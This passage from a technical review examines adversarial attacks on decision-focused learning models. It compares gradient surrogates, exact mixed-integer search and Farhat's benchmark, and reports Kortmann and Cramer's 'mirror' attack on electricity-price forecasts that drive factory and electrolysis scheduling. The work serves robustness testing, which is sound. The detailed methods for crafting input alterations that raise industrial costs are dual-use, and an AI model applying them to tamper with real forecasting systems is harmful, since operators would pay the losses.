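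This gradient is exact, but it can still be zero at the start of an attack. In the freight problem, the clean forecast errors are (0.2, 0.2), and $P_H$ maps them to (0, 0). The clean split of the freight is optimal, so regret is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. A tiny random change is enough to make the gradient nonzero. For example, lowering $z_2$ by 0.001 gives a slope of −0.2 in $z_2$, so the attack keeps lowering $z_2$.

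Larger plateaus also occur. In *You Shall Pass*, Veviurko, Boehmer and de Weerdt (2023) prove that even with a curved objective, the gradient vanishes when the active constraints block every movement that would change the true objective to first order. In the freight problem, this happens when the predicted gap between the routes exceeds 10. All 10 tonnes then go to one route, and small changes to the input do not alter the decision. For training, they replace the permitted set with a smoother one near the current decision, so that the decision can move in more directions.

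### Perturbing the solver's input

The last of the main routes treats the solver as a black box. It changes the forecast by a finite amount, solves again and compares the two actions. For a linear objective with true costs $c$, the formula in *Learning with Differentiable Algorithms* (2022) becomes

$$g \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(x^\star(\hat{c} + \lambda c) - x^\star(\hat{c})\right).$$

The method comes from *Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers* (2019), which describes the trade-off in choosing $\lambda$. A value near zero gives the correct gradient, but that gradient is zero and therefore uninformative. A larger value gives a usable gradient at more forecasts but approximates the true loss less closely.

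Code written for training will fail here in a way that no choice of $\lambda$ can repair. If the clean decision is right, the same action is cheapest under both $\hat{c}$ and $c$. It is then also cheapest under $\hat{c} + \lambda c$, so the estimate is always zero. An attacker should subtract the true costs instead:

$$g \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(x^\star(\hat{c}) - x^\star(\hat{c} - \lambda c)\right).$$

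With $\lambda = 1.5$, the perturbed costs in the two-route system are −4.8 for A and −5.8 for B. The solver switches to B, and the slope in $z_2$ is −13.3.

The subtracted version also explains why SPO+ fails. Doubling all costs never changes the decision, so solving with $2\hat{c} - c$ is the same as solving with $\hat{c} - c/2$. On any input that the system decides correctly, the SPO+ subgradient therefore equals the subtracted estimate with $\lambda = 1/2$, but the two-route system needs a $\lambda$ above 1.

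| Source of the search direction | Setting | Slope in $z_2$ at the clean input |
|---|---|---|
| Exact regret | none | 0 |
| SPO+ | none | 0 |
| Softmax choice | $\tau = 1$ | −4.2 |
| Quadratic regularisation | $\mu = 0.5$ | 0 |
| Quadratic regularisation | $\mu = 2$ | −5 |
| True costs added to the forecast | any $\lambda$ | 0 |
| True costs subtracted from the forecast | $\lambda = 1.5$ | −13.3 |

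All of these directions have zero slope in $z_1$, so every one with a non-zero entry finds the attack.

### When a non-zero gradient misleads

A surrogate can also have a clear slope that leads nowhere. Add a third route, D, to the original two. It truly costs 20, and the model predicts

$$D = 80 z_1 - 10 z_2 + 6.24,$$

which is 14.2 on the clean input. Now $2\hat{c} - c$ is (10.4, 12.4, 8.4) and D looks cheapest. SPO+ has a slope of 40 in $z_1$ and none in $z_2$, so with a Euclidean budget of 0.12 the attacker spends everything on raising $z_1$. The forecasts become 22.2, 24.2 and 23.8. SPO+ has risen from 2 to 6.8, but the system still picks A and regret is still zero. This is exactly the alteration that the prediction-focused attack chose on the two-route system. Lowering $z_2$ would have led to B and a regret of 2.

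The attack fails because D is a high-regret choice that the attack can't quite induce, yet SPO+ increases as the attack gets closer to inducing it. The softmax choice has the same weakness at a temperature of 1, where the useless alteration has an expected regret of 1.71 and the effective one only 1.26. At a temperature of 0.3, the figures are 0.05 and 1.58, so the attack favours the effective alteration.

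A more dependable method, where the number of actions allows it, is to aim at each rival action in turn. For a rival $x_k$, the attacker minimises its predicted disadvantage against the clean choice $x_0$,

$$m(z + \delta)^\top (x_k - x_0),$$

and keeps whichever alteration leads to the highest actual regret. This loss has no plateaus apart from those of the model itself. Aimed at B, it lowers $z_2$ straight away.

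Kortmann and Cramer aim at a whole forecast. Their target mirrors the day's predicted prices around their mean $\bar{c}$ and triples the deviations,

$$\tilde{c} = \bar{c} - 3(\hat{c} - \bar{c}),$$

so that expensive hours look cheap. The attack minimises the squared distance between the forecast and this target, and needs no gradient from the optimiser. On the two-route system the target is (14.2, 8.2), and moving towards it means lowering $z_2$. The target takes no account of the factory's constraints, however, and Kortmann and Cramer conclude that attack designs should include the optimiser's sensitivities.

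A failed gradient attack may therefore reflect a poor search direction and say little about the model's robustness.

None of these methods depends on how the model was trained. Farhat tested the two-stage model only with the prediction-focused attack, because that model had no surrogate decision loss. But a tester can attach the optimiser to the trained model without changing its weights, then compute $g$ from the forecast and the true costs. *PyEPO* (2022), a software library for decision-focused training, already includes SPO+, and the same code can differentiate with respect to the input instead of the weights. Using the same set of attacks on every model also makes the comparison fairer, since otherwise a model may look robust only because its own surrogate produces a weak attack.

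### Exact search on small systems

Some systems are small enough that a solver can find the strongest attack within the budget without gradients, and guarantee that no stronger one exists. In *E2E-AT*, Xu, Wang and Teng (2024) write the whole system, from the input to the final cost, as linear constraints in which some variables must be 0 or 1. A mixed-integer solver can then find the highest cost that any alteration within the budget can cause.

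Their network uses ReLU units, each of which outputs $h = \max(0, a)$, where $a$ is a linear function of the previous layer. If $a$ always lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, the following constraints describe the unit exactly:

$$h \ge a, \quad h \ge 0, \quad h \le u v, \quad h \le a - l(1 - v), \quad v \in \{0, 1\}.$$

Setting $v = 1$ forces $h = a$, and setting $v = 0$ forces $h = 0$.

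The optimiser is a quadratic programme, which minimises $\frac{1}{2} x^\top Q x + q^\top x$. In a simplified version with only inequality constraints, $Rx + S\hat{c} \le t$, its KKT conditions become

$$Qx + q + R^\top y = 0, \quad 0 \le y \le M\varphi, \quad 0 \le t - Rx - S\hat{c} \le M(1 - \varphi),$$

where each entry of $\varphi$ is 0 or 1 and $M$ is a large constant. An entry of 1 makes the corresponding constraint hold with equality, and an entry of 0 makes its multiplier zero. In this form the forecast affects the constraints, as it does in the electricity grid that Xu and colleagues study, where generators have to meet a predicted load. Predicted costs would replace $q$ in the first condition, which would still be linear.

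The method requires several things of the system:

- The network must be piecewise linear, which covers ReLU and convolutional layers.
- The decision problem must be convex, with a linear or quadratic objective. If the actions themselves must be whole numbers, as in a knapsack problem, KKT conditions do not describe the optimum.
- The quantities that the attacker can influence must not multiply the decision variables in the KKT conditions. This is why Xu and colleagues could not certify the system against changes in the electrical properties of the power lines.
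- The attacker's objective must be linear in the decision, as regret is when the objective is linear and the true costs are known.

If the constant $M$ is too small, it excludes genuine solutions and the result understates the worst case. Xu and colleagues set it to 100,000 "by experience". They also fed the alterations they found into the original optimisers and got the same costs. This confirms that the attacks achieve those costs, but $M$ may still have excluded a worse attack.

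The main limit on the exact search is solving time, which can grow exponentially with the number of binary variables. The search needs one for each ReLU unit that the attack could switch on or off and one for each inequality in the decision problem. Xu and colleagues ran it on only 15 inputs. It found higher costs than a 30-step gradient attack, both for a normally trained model and for models trained on attacked inputs. The gradient attack had therefore missed part of the damage, even in a small system with a well-behaved quadratic optimiser.

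A mixed-integer solver that runs out of time still returns the best attack it has found and an upper limit on the damage any attack could cause. If the operator can accept that limit, the tester can stop.

### Checking a gradient attack

Most deployed systems will be too large for exact search, so the tester has to rely on several imperfect attacks. Repeating one attack from random starting points is the simplest improvement. For the two-route system with a Euclidean budget of 0.12, about 24% of random starting points lie where SPO+ has a nonzero slope, and the attack succeeds from all of them. The probability that every start misses is about 43% with three starts and about 6% with ten. Xu and colleagues used three starts per input and kept the worst cost. Three starts are reasonable for their smoother problem but would be too few here.

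Restarts help less when the surrogate leads the search in the wrong direction, as in route D. The tester should therefore also vary the surrogate and its settings, including at least one method that gives a nonzero slope on correctly decided inputs. It also helps to record how often the search direction is exactly zero, because an attack that never moves from its starting point provides no evidence of robustness.

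Alterations computed on one model often work on another, so a tester can also train a second model on the same data, attack it, and apply the resulting alteration to the system under test. Kortmann and Cramer report from their earlier work that attacks made without knowledge of the forecasting or scheduling models could still worsen a factory's decisions. If the alteration computed on the second model causes more regret than the direct attack, the direct attack is weaker because of its gradient.

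Gradient-free search needs only the ability to run the system and measure regret. In the two-route system, about 4% of random alterations within the budget switch the decision, so 100 random trials would have about a 98% chance of finding one. Random trials work here because there are only two readings. When Xu and colleagues altered the properties of the power lines by up to 15%, random changes raised the average cost from 202 to 656, whereas a seven-step gradient attack raised it to 3,468. A directed search, which keeps each random change that increases the cost and builds on it, should do better than independent trials. On a plateau, though, it gets no more guidance from the results of its trials than a gradient attack gets from the gradient.

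The tester can also check the search by running it at several budgets. A larger budget permits every attack that a smaller one does, so the worst regret can't fall as the budget grows. If the measured regret falls, the search has missed attacks that it found at a smaller budget. Another check is to run both the gradient attack and an exact search on a small version of the system, which gives a rough idea of how much the gradient attack misses.

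Finally, the tester should take the highest regret that any attack achieved on each input, then average these values over the inputs. Suppose one attack causes a regret of 2 on the first of two inputs and 0 on the second, and another attack does the reverse. Each attack causes an average regret of 1, but an attacker who can try both on each input causes an average of 2.

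## Comparing the two kinds of model under both attacks

Farhat's 2023 benchmark was the first to run both attacks on a range of trained models, and no later study appears to have repeated the comparison. In related, more recent work, *3D-Learning* (2026) tests decision-focused models on shifted and randomly corrupted data, and *Decision-Focused Learning in Network Interdiction Games* (2026) trains them against an opponent who changes the costs themselves. Kortmann and Cramer attack price forecasts that feed a factory scheduler. Farhat's results are therefore still the main direct evidence, but they come from an early study with a simple attack, and its design cannot establish which kind of model is more robust.

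### The benchmark

Farhat compared a two-stage model with ten decision-focused methods on three tasks, each in two versions:

- In the knapsack task, the system selects half-hour slots in the Irish electricity market to get the highest total value. Each day has 48 slots, with weights of 3, 5 or 7 that add up to 240, and the capacity is 60 or 120. A linear model predicts the value of each slot from eight features, such as weather and expected demand.
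- In the portfolio task, a linear model predicts the returns of several assets from synthetic data, and the solver maximises the total return within a limit on risk. The degree, 1 or 16, sets how far the true relationship departs from a straight line.
- In the Warcraft task, the system finds paths across the same kind of game map that Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues used, with a grid of 12×12 or 24×24 cells that each cost between 0.8 and 9.2 to cross.

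The ten methods include SPO+ and the black-box method, which perturbs the solver's input. Implicit maximum likelihood estimation (I-MLE) resembles the black-box method but adds random noise. Quadratic regularisation and an interior-point method differentiate a smoothed optimiser. The Fenchel–Young loss trains the model to imitate the best action. The other four, a contrastive loss called MAP and three ranking losses, train the model to rank good actions above worse ones. The interior-point method could not handle the portfolio task's quadratic risk limit, and neither it nor quadratic regularisation was practical on Warcraft.

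Each attack took one gradient sign step, with a max-norm budget of 0.01, 0.1 or 0.15. Farhat averaged the results over ten trials and scored them with four measures. Writing $\tilde{z}$ for the altered input, they are the averages over the test set of:

- the mean accuracy error, $\|m(\tilde{z}) - c\|$, which compares the attacked forecast with the truth;
- the fooling error, $|m(\tilde{z}) - m(z)|$, which compares it with the clean forecast;
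- the relative regret error, which is regret under attack divided by the cost (or value) of the best action;
- the fooling relative regret error, which is the absolute change in relative regret caused by the attack.

The fooling measure counts improvements as damage. If an attack raises relative regret from 5% to 10% on one input and lowers it from 10% to 5% on another, average regret stays at 7.5%, but the fooling measure is 5 percentage points. On the portfolio task, the best achievable return is sometimes zero, so Farhat reported absolute regret instead of dividing regret by that return.

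### Results by task

Farhat calls a model robust if its results change little under both attacks. These are the methods that came out best:

| Task | Most robust decisions | Most robust forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Knapsack, capacity 60 | Black-box, I-MLE | Fenchel–Young, listwise and pairwise ranking, MAP |
| Knapsack, capacity 120 | Quadratic regularisation, two-stage, black-box, I-MLE | Fenchel–Young, listwise and pairwise ranking, MAP |
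| Portfolio, degree 1 | Black-box, I-MLE, Fenchel–Young | Fenchel–Young, MAP |
| Portfolio, degree 16 | Fenchel–Young, listwise ranking | Fenchel–Young, listwise ranking, MAP |
| Warcraft, both sizes | SPO+, black-box, I-MLE | Fenchel–Young, MAP |

The most striking result came from the knapsack task, where models with low regret on clean inputs held up best under the prediction-focused attack and worst under the decision-focused one. Models with high clean regret showed the opposite pattern. Farhat's explanation is that a low-regret model has learned which differences matter to the decision, so an attack on accuracy mostly misses them, but an attack on the decision can exploit them. The decision-focused attack has less to exploit in a model that never found the optimal decision.

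The individual rankings only partly fit this pattern. SPO+ fits it, with good results under the prediction-focused attack and poor ones under the decision-focused attack at both capacities. But the black-box method and I-MLE were among the most robust overall. Both also had lower regret than the two-stage model on this task in the clean tests by Mandi, Kotary and colleagues, whose training settings Farhat reused.

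On the portfolio and Warcraft tasks, prediction errors were low and most models withstood both attacks. MAP was the exception on Warcraft, with the largest prediction error and the most damage to its decisions.

Based on these results, Farhat hypothesises that a model's decisions are robust when the model finds the optimal actions and its predictions also stay near the true values. Models that decide well despite inaccurate predictions would be more vulnerable, as on the knapsack task.

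### Testing the accuracy hypothesis

The bound on regret implies one version of the hypothesis, that a model whose predictions stay accurate *under attack* must also have low regret. Farhat's mean accuracy error uses the attacked forecast, so some link between that measure and regret is expected. A tester can't use this link to predict which models will stay accurate under attack.

A more useful version would say that accuracy on clean inputs predicts robustness. The two-route system shows that this is false in general. Multiply both of its predictions by 10:

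$$A = 1000 z_1 - 100 z_2, \qquad B = 1000 z_1 + 100 z_2.$$

The clean forecasts become 102 and 122, when the true costs are 10 and 12. The predicted gap between the routes grows from 2 to 20, but its slope in $z_2$ grows from 20 to 200, so the smallest alteration that changes the decision is still 0.1. With a Euclidean budget of 0.12, the two models compare as follows:

| Model | Attack | Mean squared error | Regret |
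|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.04 | 0 |
| Original | Prediction-focused | 148.84 | 0 |
| Original | Decision-focused | 1.48 | 2 |
| Multiplied by 10 | None | 10,282 | 0 |
| Multiplied by 10 | Prediction-focused | about 48,900 | 0 |
| Multiplied by 10 | Decision-focused | 10,210 | 2 |

The second model's predictions are too inaccurate to be useful as forecasts, but its decisions are exactly as robust as the first model's. The decision-focused attack makes those predictions slightly more accurate.

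Spitzer and Sanson (2026), in *Managing Solution Stability in Decision-Focused Learning with Cost Regularization*, prove the related result that a forecast's stability radius, its distance to the nearest boundary of its decision region, grows in proportion when the forecast is scaled up. A larger radius would help against an attacker who tampers with the forecast on its way to the solver, but not against one who alters the model's input, because the model magnifies the effect of that alteration by the same factor.

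Two equally accurate models can also differ in robustness. Suppose another model predicts

$$A = 100 z_1 - 5 z_2 - 0.5, \qquad B = 100 z_1 + 5 z_2 + 0.5.$$

On the clean input it gives the same forecasts as the original, 10.2 and 12.2, but the attacker now has to lower $z_2$ by 0.2 to change the decision. Which model is more accurate on other inputs depends on how strongly the true costs vary with $z_2$. If they vary strongly, accuracy and robustness conflict, because an accurate model has to respond strongly to $z_2$ and an attacker who falsifies the reading can exploit that response.

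The knapsack result has another possible explanation. In the survey's version of the task, one linear function $\hat{c}_t = w^\top z_t + b$ predicts the value of every slot $t$ from that slot's own features. With a max-norm budget of $\varepsilon$, an attacker can move each prediction by at most $s = \varepsilon \|w\|_1$. The prediction-focused step moves every prediction by exactly $s$, up if it is already too high and down if it is too low.

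Suppose a system can choose only one of two items of equal weight. Their true values are 8 and 10, and an accurate model predicts 8.5 and 9.6. If $s = 1$, the prediction-focused attack raises the first prediction to 9.5 and lowers the second to 8.6, and the system picks the wrong item. Multiplying the model's predictions by 10 gives 85 and 96, and $s$ becomes 10. Both predictions are now far too high, so the same attack raises them to 95 and 106, and the system still picks the right item. A decision-focused attack would make them 95 and 86, which changes the decision just as it does for the accurate model.

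A decision-focused model can therefore resist the prediction-focused attack simply because its predictions are all wrong in the same direction. This protection is incomplete when items have different weights, because adding the same amount to every value favours lighter items. Farhat's measures do not include the sign of the errors, so it is unclear how much of the knapsack result this effect explains. However, it can still make inaccurate models look robust when they have not learned which differences matter.

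The same calculation shows why the fooling error is hard to interpret. Under the prediction-focused attack it equals $\varepsilon \|w\|_1$ per slot, so it measures only the size of the model's weights. Dividing a model's forecasts by 10 would cut its fooling error tenfold without changing any decision. The forecasts of the Fenchel–Young and MAP models changed little on every task, possibly only because these models predicted smaller numbers.

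Farhat also infers from the high prediction errors that the knapsack problem must have several equally good solutions, but large decision regions would also explain the errors. Exact ties between solutions are unlikely because the item values include continuous random noise.

Errors are also hard to compare across the three tasks because their scales differ. The noise in the knapsack values has a variance of 25, so even a model that predicted everything except the noise would miss each value by about 4 on average. Typical portfolio returns are about 0.1, so a forecast that was wrong by 100% would have an absolute error of only about 0.1. Absolute regret on the portfolio task is small for the same reason. A rise of 0.01 would look negligible on a plot but could mean losing a tenth of the return. Testing the hypothesis properly would require comparing models within the same task, measuring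 errors relative to the true values, and rescaling forecasts to remove differences that can't affect the decision.

### Unequal attacks

The most obvious gap in the benchmark is that the two-stage model was not tested against the decision-focused attack. Its place among the most robust models at capacity 120 therefore rests on one attack, while the decision-focused models were tested against two.

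The decision-focused models did not all face the same attack either, because Farhat attacked each one using the surrogate it was trained with. On the knapsack task, the attack based on the black-box method's surrogate may have been unable to change any decision.

Let $\hat{x}$ be the system's current selection, with 1 for each chosen slot and 0 for the rest, and let $x'$ be the selection that the method gets when it adds a multiple of the true values to the forecast. In the form used for training, the gradient of the loss with respect to the predicted values is proportional to $\hat{x} - x'$. An attacker who follows it raises the predicted value of every slot that is only in $\hat{x}$ and lowers that of every slot that is only in $x'$, all by the same amount $s$. The predicted lead of $\hat{x}$ over any other selection $x$ then changes by

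$$s\,(\hat{x} - x')^\top(\hat{x} - x) \ge 0.$$

The product can't be negative, because a slot only in $\hat{x}$ contributes $1 - x_i$ and a slot only in $x'$ contributes $x_i$. So no other selection improves relative to the current one, and the decision stays the same at every budget.

Suppose the true values are again 8 and 10 but the model predicts 10 and 9, so the system wrongly picks the first item. Adding the true values to the predictions gives 18 and 19, which favours the second item. The attack therefore raises the first prediction and lowers the second, to 11 and 8 if $s = 1$. This widens the gap in favour of the wrong item from 1 to 3, but regret does not change because the system still picks the first item.

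If Farhat's code follows the published descriptions of the model and the method, this attack would make even a fragile model look perfectly robust. The benchmark did rank the black-box method among the most robust at both capacities. I-MLE, which ranked alongside it, uses nearly the same gradient with random noise added.

The Fenchel–Young loss can fail in the same way. When its noise is much smaller than the differences between predicted values, its gradient is $\hat{x} - x^\star(c)$, and the same argument applies with the truly best selection in place of $x'$. Farhat used a noise setting of 0.005 at capacity 60 and 0.5 at capacity 120. At capacity 60, the Fenchel–Young model did well under the decision-focused attack and poorly under the prediction-focused one.

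That combination is suspicious. Both attacks draw from the same set of alterations, so the strongest decision-focused attack must cause at least as much regret as any prediction-focused attack on the same model. Farhat's comments are about how each model compares with the others, and a model can compare worse under one attack and better under another without contradicting this. But if the model's actual regret was higher under the prediction-focused attack, the decision-focused search failed to find the strongest attack.

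SPO+ does not have this defect. Its gradient compares the best selection with one computed from exaggerated forecast errors, so following the gradient can change the current selection. SPO+ may have looked vulnerable on the knapsack task partly because the attack using this gradient worked.

Mandi and colleagues show that quadratic regularisation can leave an attack with a zero gradient even when the system picks the wrong item. Their example has two items, worth 0.8 and 0.4, and the system can pick only one.

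The size of a model's forecasts also affects the strength of the attack. Spitzer and Sanson point out that a surrogate's perturbation stays the same size during training, while the predicted costs can grow or shrink. A perturbation size that worked at the start can therefore end up too small to give a useful direction, or so large that it alone determines the decision.

In the two-route system, multiplying the model's forecasts by 10 reduces the share of random starting points where SPO+ has a nonzero slope from about 24% to about 5.5%, even though the original and scaled models are equally easy to attack. With a linear objective, a tester can avoid this problem by rescaling every model's forecasts to a common size before computing the surrogate. The rescaling doesn't change any decisions, and it gives the attack the same chance against each model.

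Using only one step may also have favoured the prediction-focused attack. On the knapsack task, a single sign step is the strongest possible prediction-focused attack, because the model is linear and each slot has its own features. A single decision-focused step is not guaranteed to be the strongest decision-focused attack, so the benchmark may understate the damage that a decision-focused attacker could do relative to one who targets accuracy.

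Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues found barely visible map changes that redirect the chosen paths, which is a separate reason to doubt the robustness on Warcraft. They did not test how costly the redirected paths were or use Farhat's budgets, so the two findings don't strictly conflict. But a stronger search might have found weaknesses that the one-step attack missed.

### Different starting points

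An attack can do less damage to a model that already makes poor decisions. Suppose an attack raises one model's relative regret from 5% to 15% and another's from 20% to 22%. The second model looks more robust by Farhat's definition, because its regret rises by only 2 percentage points, compared with 10 for the first. But the first model makes better decisions both with and without the attack, so an operator should choose it.

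Regret may also have an upper limit. If the worst action that the attacker could induce has a regret of 25%, the first model's regret rose by 10 of a possible 20 percentage points and the second's by 2 of a possible 5. The difference in robustness is much smaller when measured as a share of the possible increase (50% against 40%). *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) divides regret by the worst possible regret on each problem to put its results on a scale from 0 to 1. A tester could use the same worst case to estimate how far each model's regret could have risen from its level before the attack.

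A ceiling like this may have affected the benchmark results. In clean tests on the portfolio task, Mandi, Kotary and colleagues found that the black-box method, I-MLE and the Fenchel–Young loss all had higher regret than the two-stage model. Farhat found that the same three methods made the most robust decisions at degree 1. A ceiling could also explain why knapsack models with high clean regret changed little under the decision-focused attack, but not why they did worst under the prediction-focused attack.

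The electricity grid experiment by Xu and colleagues shows how much the starting point can matter. They trained one model to minimise the grid's operating cost on clean data, and another to minimise squared error on attacked inputs, with a training budget of 0.03. Both then faced attacks on the operating cost:

| Attack budget | Cost-trained model | Model trained on squared error under attack |
|---|---|---|
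| None | 201.6 | 437.0 |
| 0.01 | 653.6 | 653.6 |
| 0.02 | 1,188.5 | 886.3 |
| 0.03 | 1,792.1 | 1,125.5 |

At a budget of 0.01, the attack adds 452 to the first model's cost and only 217 to the second's, but the operator ends up paying the same. At 0.03 the second model is clearly cheaper under attack. Whether it is the better choice depends on how often attacks happen. If a share $p$ of inputs is attacked at this budget, the average costs are equal when

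$$201.6 + 1590.5\,p = 437.0 + 688.5\,p,$$

which gives $p \approx 0.26$. The operator would need to expect attacks on more than about a quarter of inputs to prefer the second model on average cost, though someone worried about rare, very expensive days might prefer it sooner.

This experiment can't show which training objective makes a model more robust. The two models differ both in what they minimise and in whether their training included attacks, and Xu and colleagues did not test an ordinary two-stage model.

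### Reading a full comparison

A fair test would measure prediction error and regret for a two-stage model and a decision-focused model, on clean data and under each attack, giving twelve numbers. The tester should first check that the attacks worked. For each model, regret should be at least as high under the decision-focused attack as under the prediction-focused one, and the reverse should hold for prediction error. If either check fails, the other attack has produced a stronger alteration, and the tester should use it in place of the weaker one and improve the search.

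The remaining patterns have fairly direct readings:

| Pattern | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Prediction error rises sharply, but regret stays low under both attacks | The decisions are robust at this budget. The forecasts may still be unsafe for other uses. |
| Regret rises only under the decision-focused attack | The largest forecast errors don't affect the decision, but smaller ones do. A test of accuracy alone would miss this. |
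| Regret rises by a similar amount under both attacks | Attacking accuracy also damages decisions, as it would if regret were half the squared error. |
| The models have very different errors but similar regret throughout | The difference in accuracy has little effect on these decisions. It may come from scale or a common offset. |
| One model has lower regret both before and after the decision-focused attack | That model is the better choice for this optimiser and budget, even if its regret rises more. |
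| One model has lower clean regret but higher regret under attack | The choice depends on how often the operator expects attacks and how much extreme losses matter. |

Farhat's benchmark can't distinguish most of these patterns because it includes no result for the two-stage model under a decision-focused attack.

The choice of test inputs can also hide a difference between the models. Liu describes a choice between a route with a fixed cost and one whose average cost depends on a feature that ranges from 0 to 8. Only values up to about 2 matter much for learning which route to take, because the best route is clear at higher values. If a tester spread the inputs evenly over the range, about three quarters of them would be above 2, and a small-budget attack might change few or none of those decisions. Average regret would then look low even if the model failed on most of the close decisions.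 Reporting the share of decisions that changed, and the average regret among those, would reveal such failures.

Finally, the tester should train each kind of model several times, because two models trained with the same method can differ in how close their forecasts are to the point where the decision changes. If the ranking of the two kinds changes between training runs, the tester cannot attribute the difference to the training objective.

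## A test on electricity price forecasts and factory scheduling

Kortmann and Cramer ran a test close to one missing from Farhat's benchmark, a decision-focused attack on a model trained for accuracy. They trained a neural network to forecast German electricity prices and used its forecasts to schedule a flexible factory. They then attacked the network with a prediction-focused attack and with their mirror attack, which is designed to turn the day's price profile upside down. The mirror attack cost the factory more, even though the prediction-focused attack moved the forecast two to three times as far.

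### The forecaster and the factory

The network is a two-stage model with about 374,000 parameters. It predicts all 24 hourly prices of the next day at once. Kortmann and Cramer used market data from 2023 and 2024 and held back November 2024 for testing.

The illustrative factory uses 1 MW on average. It can cut consumption to 0.5 MW or raise it above the average by a margin called the oversizing, which ranges from 5% to 50%. A tank holds three hours' worth of product and must be half full at the start and end of each day. A linear programme sets the hourly consumption to minimise cost under the forecast prices, and the factory then pays the actual market prices.

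The comparison is with a factory that runs at a constant rate. Without an attack, flexible scheduling saved 3.2% of the electricity bill with 5% oversizing and 8.3% with 50%. If $C(\varepsilon)$ is the cost under an attack with budget $\varepsilon$, the share of these savings that survives is

$$\frac{C_{\text{steady}} - C(\varepsilon)}{C_{\text{steady}} - C(0)}.$$

A value of zero means the factory would have paid the same for electricity by running at a constant rate, and a negative value means it would have paid less. Each euro that an attack adds to the bill increases regret by one euro.

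The budget applies to each input separately, and a budget of 1 is roughly one standard deviation. Kortmann and Cramer tested budgets up to 0.5. They removed negative values and night-time solar power from the altered data, since anyone checking the data would notice them. From plots of the altered inputs, they judged 0.1 to be the largest budget at which a human user might miss the changes. They did not test this judgement on operators or detection software.

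### What the attacks cost

| | Prediction-focused attack | Mirror attack |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the forecast | Two to three times larger | Smaller |
| Savings kept at a budget of 0.1 | 90–95% | About 90% |
| Savings kept at a budget of 0.5 | More than 70% | About none |

These results pass both of the checks suggested for Farhat's benchmark, because the prediction-focused attack did more damage to the forecast and the mirror attack did more damage to the decision. But at a budget of 0.1, the difference in cost is small. The attacks' effects differ clearly only at budgets that Kortmann and Cramer think a person would notice.

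Under attack, factories with different amounts of flexibility kept a similar share of their savings. The more flexible factories lost more money because they had more savings to lose. Losing a tenth of an 8.3% saving adds about 0.8% to the electricity bill, compared with 0.3% for a factory that saves 3.2%. When the mirror attack's budget exceeded 0.35, the most flexible factories, which usually have the lowest costs, had the highest, because they had adapted their schedules most closely to a false forecast.

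Kortmann and Cramer also measured how much the solver's answer changed. A solver identifies each corner of the permitted set by a basis, the group of variables it solves for while the others stay at their limits. At a budget of 0.5, about 45% of the basis changed with 50% oversizing, but only 5% with 5% oversizing. The mirror attack changed more of the basis than the prediction-focused attack. This supports the idea that the mirror attack works by moving the solver to different corners, but the measure is rough because it doesn't include the cost of a move and several bases can describe the same schedule.

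### Why a uniform price shift does no harm

The prediction-focused attack tends to raise or lower the whole price profile. Adding the same amount to every price does not change the best schedule, because the factory has to produce a fixed total each day. Without efficiency losses, this also fixes its total electricity use $E$, so raising every predicted price by $k$ adds the same $kE$ to the predicted cost of every schedule. For the 1 MW factory, a shift of €50 per MWh adds €1,200 a day. Kortmann and Cramer instead explain the attack's small effect by noting that scaling the objective of a linear programme does not change the solution, which is true but does not cover adding a constant to every price.

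The fixed total also shows what the mirror attack is aiming for. Let $p_t$ be the consumption in hour $t$. If the forecast reached the mirror target, $\tilde{c}_t = \bar{c} - 3(\hat{c}_t - \bar{c})$, the predicted cost of a schedule would be

$$\sum_t \tilde{c}_t\,p_t = 4\bar{c}E - 3\sum_t \hat{c}_t\,p_t.$$

Minimising this means maximising $\sum_t \hat{c}_t\,p_t$, so the factory would choose the most expensive schedule according to the clean forecast.

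Suppose the forecast moves in a straight line towards the target and has covered a fraction $\lambda$ of the distance. Each hour's deviation from the mean is then $(1 - 4\lambda)$ times its original value. Until $\lambda$ reaches a quarter, the profile gets flatter but the schedule does not change. Beyond a quarter, the profile is upside down and the factory picks the worst schedule, even before the forecast reaches the target. A real network won't move every hour's price by the same fraction at once, so some hours change places in the price ranking before others and the cost rises more gradually. This may partly explain why the mirror attack did little damage at small budgets.

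A four-hour example illustrates the difference. The factory must buy 4 MWh in total, and between 0.5 and 1.5 MWh each hour. The clean forecast is correct, and running at a constant rate would cost €320.

| Forecast | Prices (€/MWh) | Mean squared change | Purchases (MWh) | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 40, 60, 100, 120 | 0 | 1.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 | €260 |
| Raised by €100 | 140, 160, 200, 220 | 10,000 | 1.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 | €260 |
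| Halfway to the mirror target | 120, 100, 60, 40 | 4,000 | 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 | €380 |

Measured by squared error, the uniform shift changes the forecast 2.5 times as much as the mirroring does, but it costs the factory nothing. The mirrored forecast turns a €60 saving into a €60 loss.

Efficiency losses weaken this protection. Suppose the uneven schedule needs 10% more electricity than the steady one to make the same amount of product. At the clean prices it costs €286, which is €34 less than running steadily. If the forecast rises by €100 in every hour, the uneven schedule appears to cost €726 and the steady one €720, so the factory runs steadily and pays €34 more than necessary. Any uniform rise above €85 changes the choice between these two schedules. If the uneven schedule needed only 1% more electricity, the rise would have to exceed €1,400, so small losses leave most of the protection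 in place.

The protection also fails if the factory can produce less on expensive days or move production to another day, because its total purchases then depend on the price level. Kortmann and Cramer's model rules this out by fixing the daily output and the tank level at midnight.

### Four electrolysis plants and twelve months

Kortmann and Cramer then set the model's limits to resemble four industrial processes that use large amounts of electricity. The fourth, PEM electrolysis, makes hydrogen from water. For November 2024, they report the savings without an attack and the extra cost caused by the mirror attack. The shares below are calculated from those figures.

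| Process | Savings without attack | Extra cost at 0.1 | Savings kept at 0.1 | Extra cost at 0.5 | Savings kept at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 (6.6%) | €2,900 | 96% | €60,400 | 25% |
| Chlor-alkali | €9,000 (4.7%) | €600 | 93% | €8,000 | 11% |
| Aluminium | €305,000 (4.1%) | €16,800 | 94% | €401,500 | −32% |
| PEM water | €896,000 (10.9%) | €40,900 | 95% | €785,500 | 12% |

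All four plants kept more than 90% of their savings at an attack budget of 0.1. For aluminium, the mirror attack turned the savings into a loss at budgets above 0.375. Under the prediction-focused attack, the plants kept almost all of their savings at a budget of 0.1 and more than 60% at 0.5.

The percentages can make the damage look smaller than it is. An attack that the PEM plant's staff might not notice would cost it about €41,000 in a month, or 0.6% of its electricity bill. Whether that matters depends on the plant's size and how long the attack lasts.

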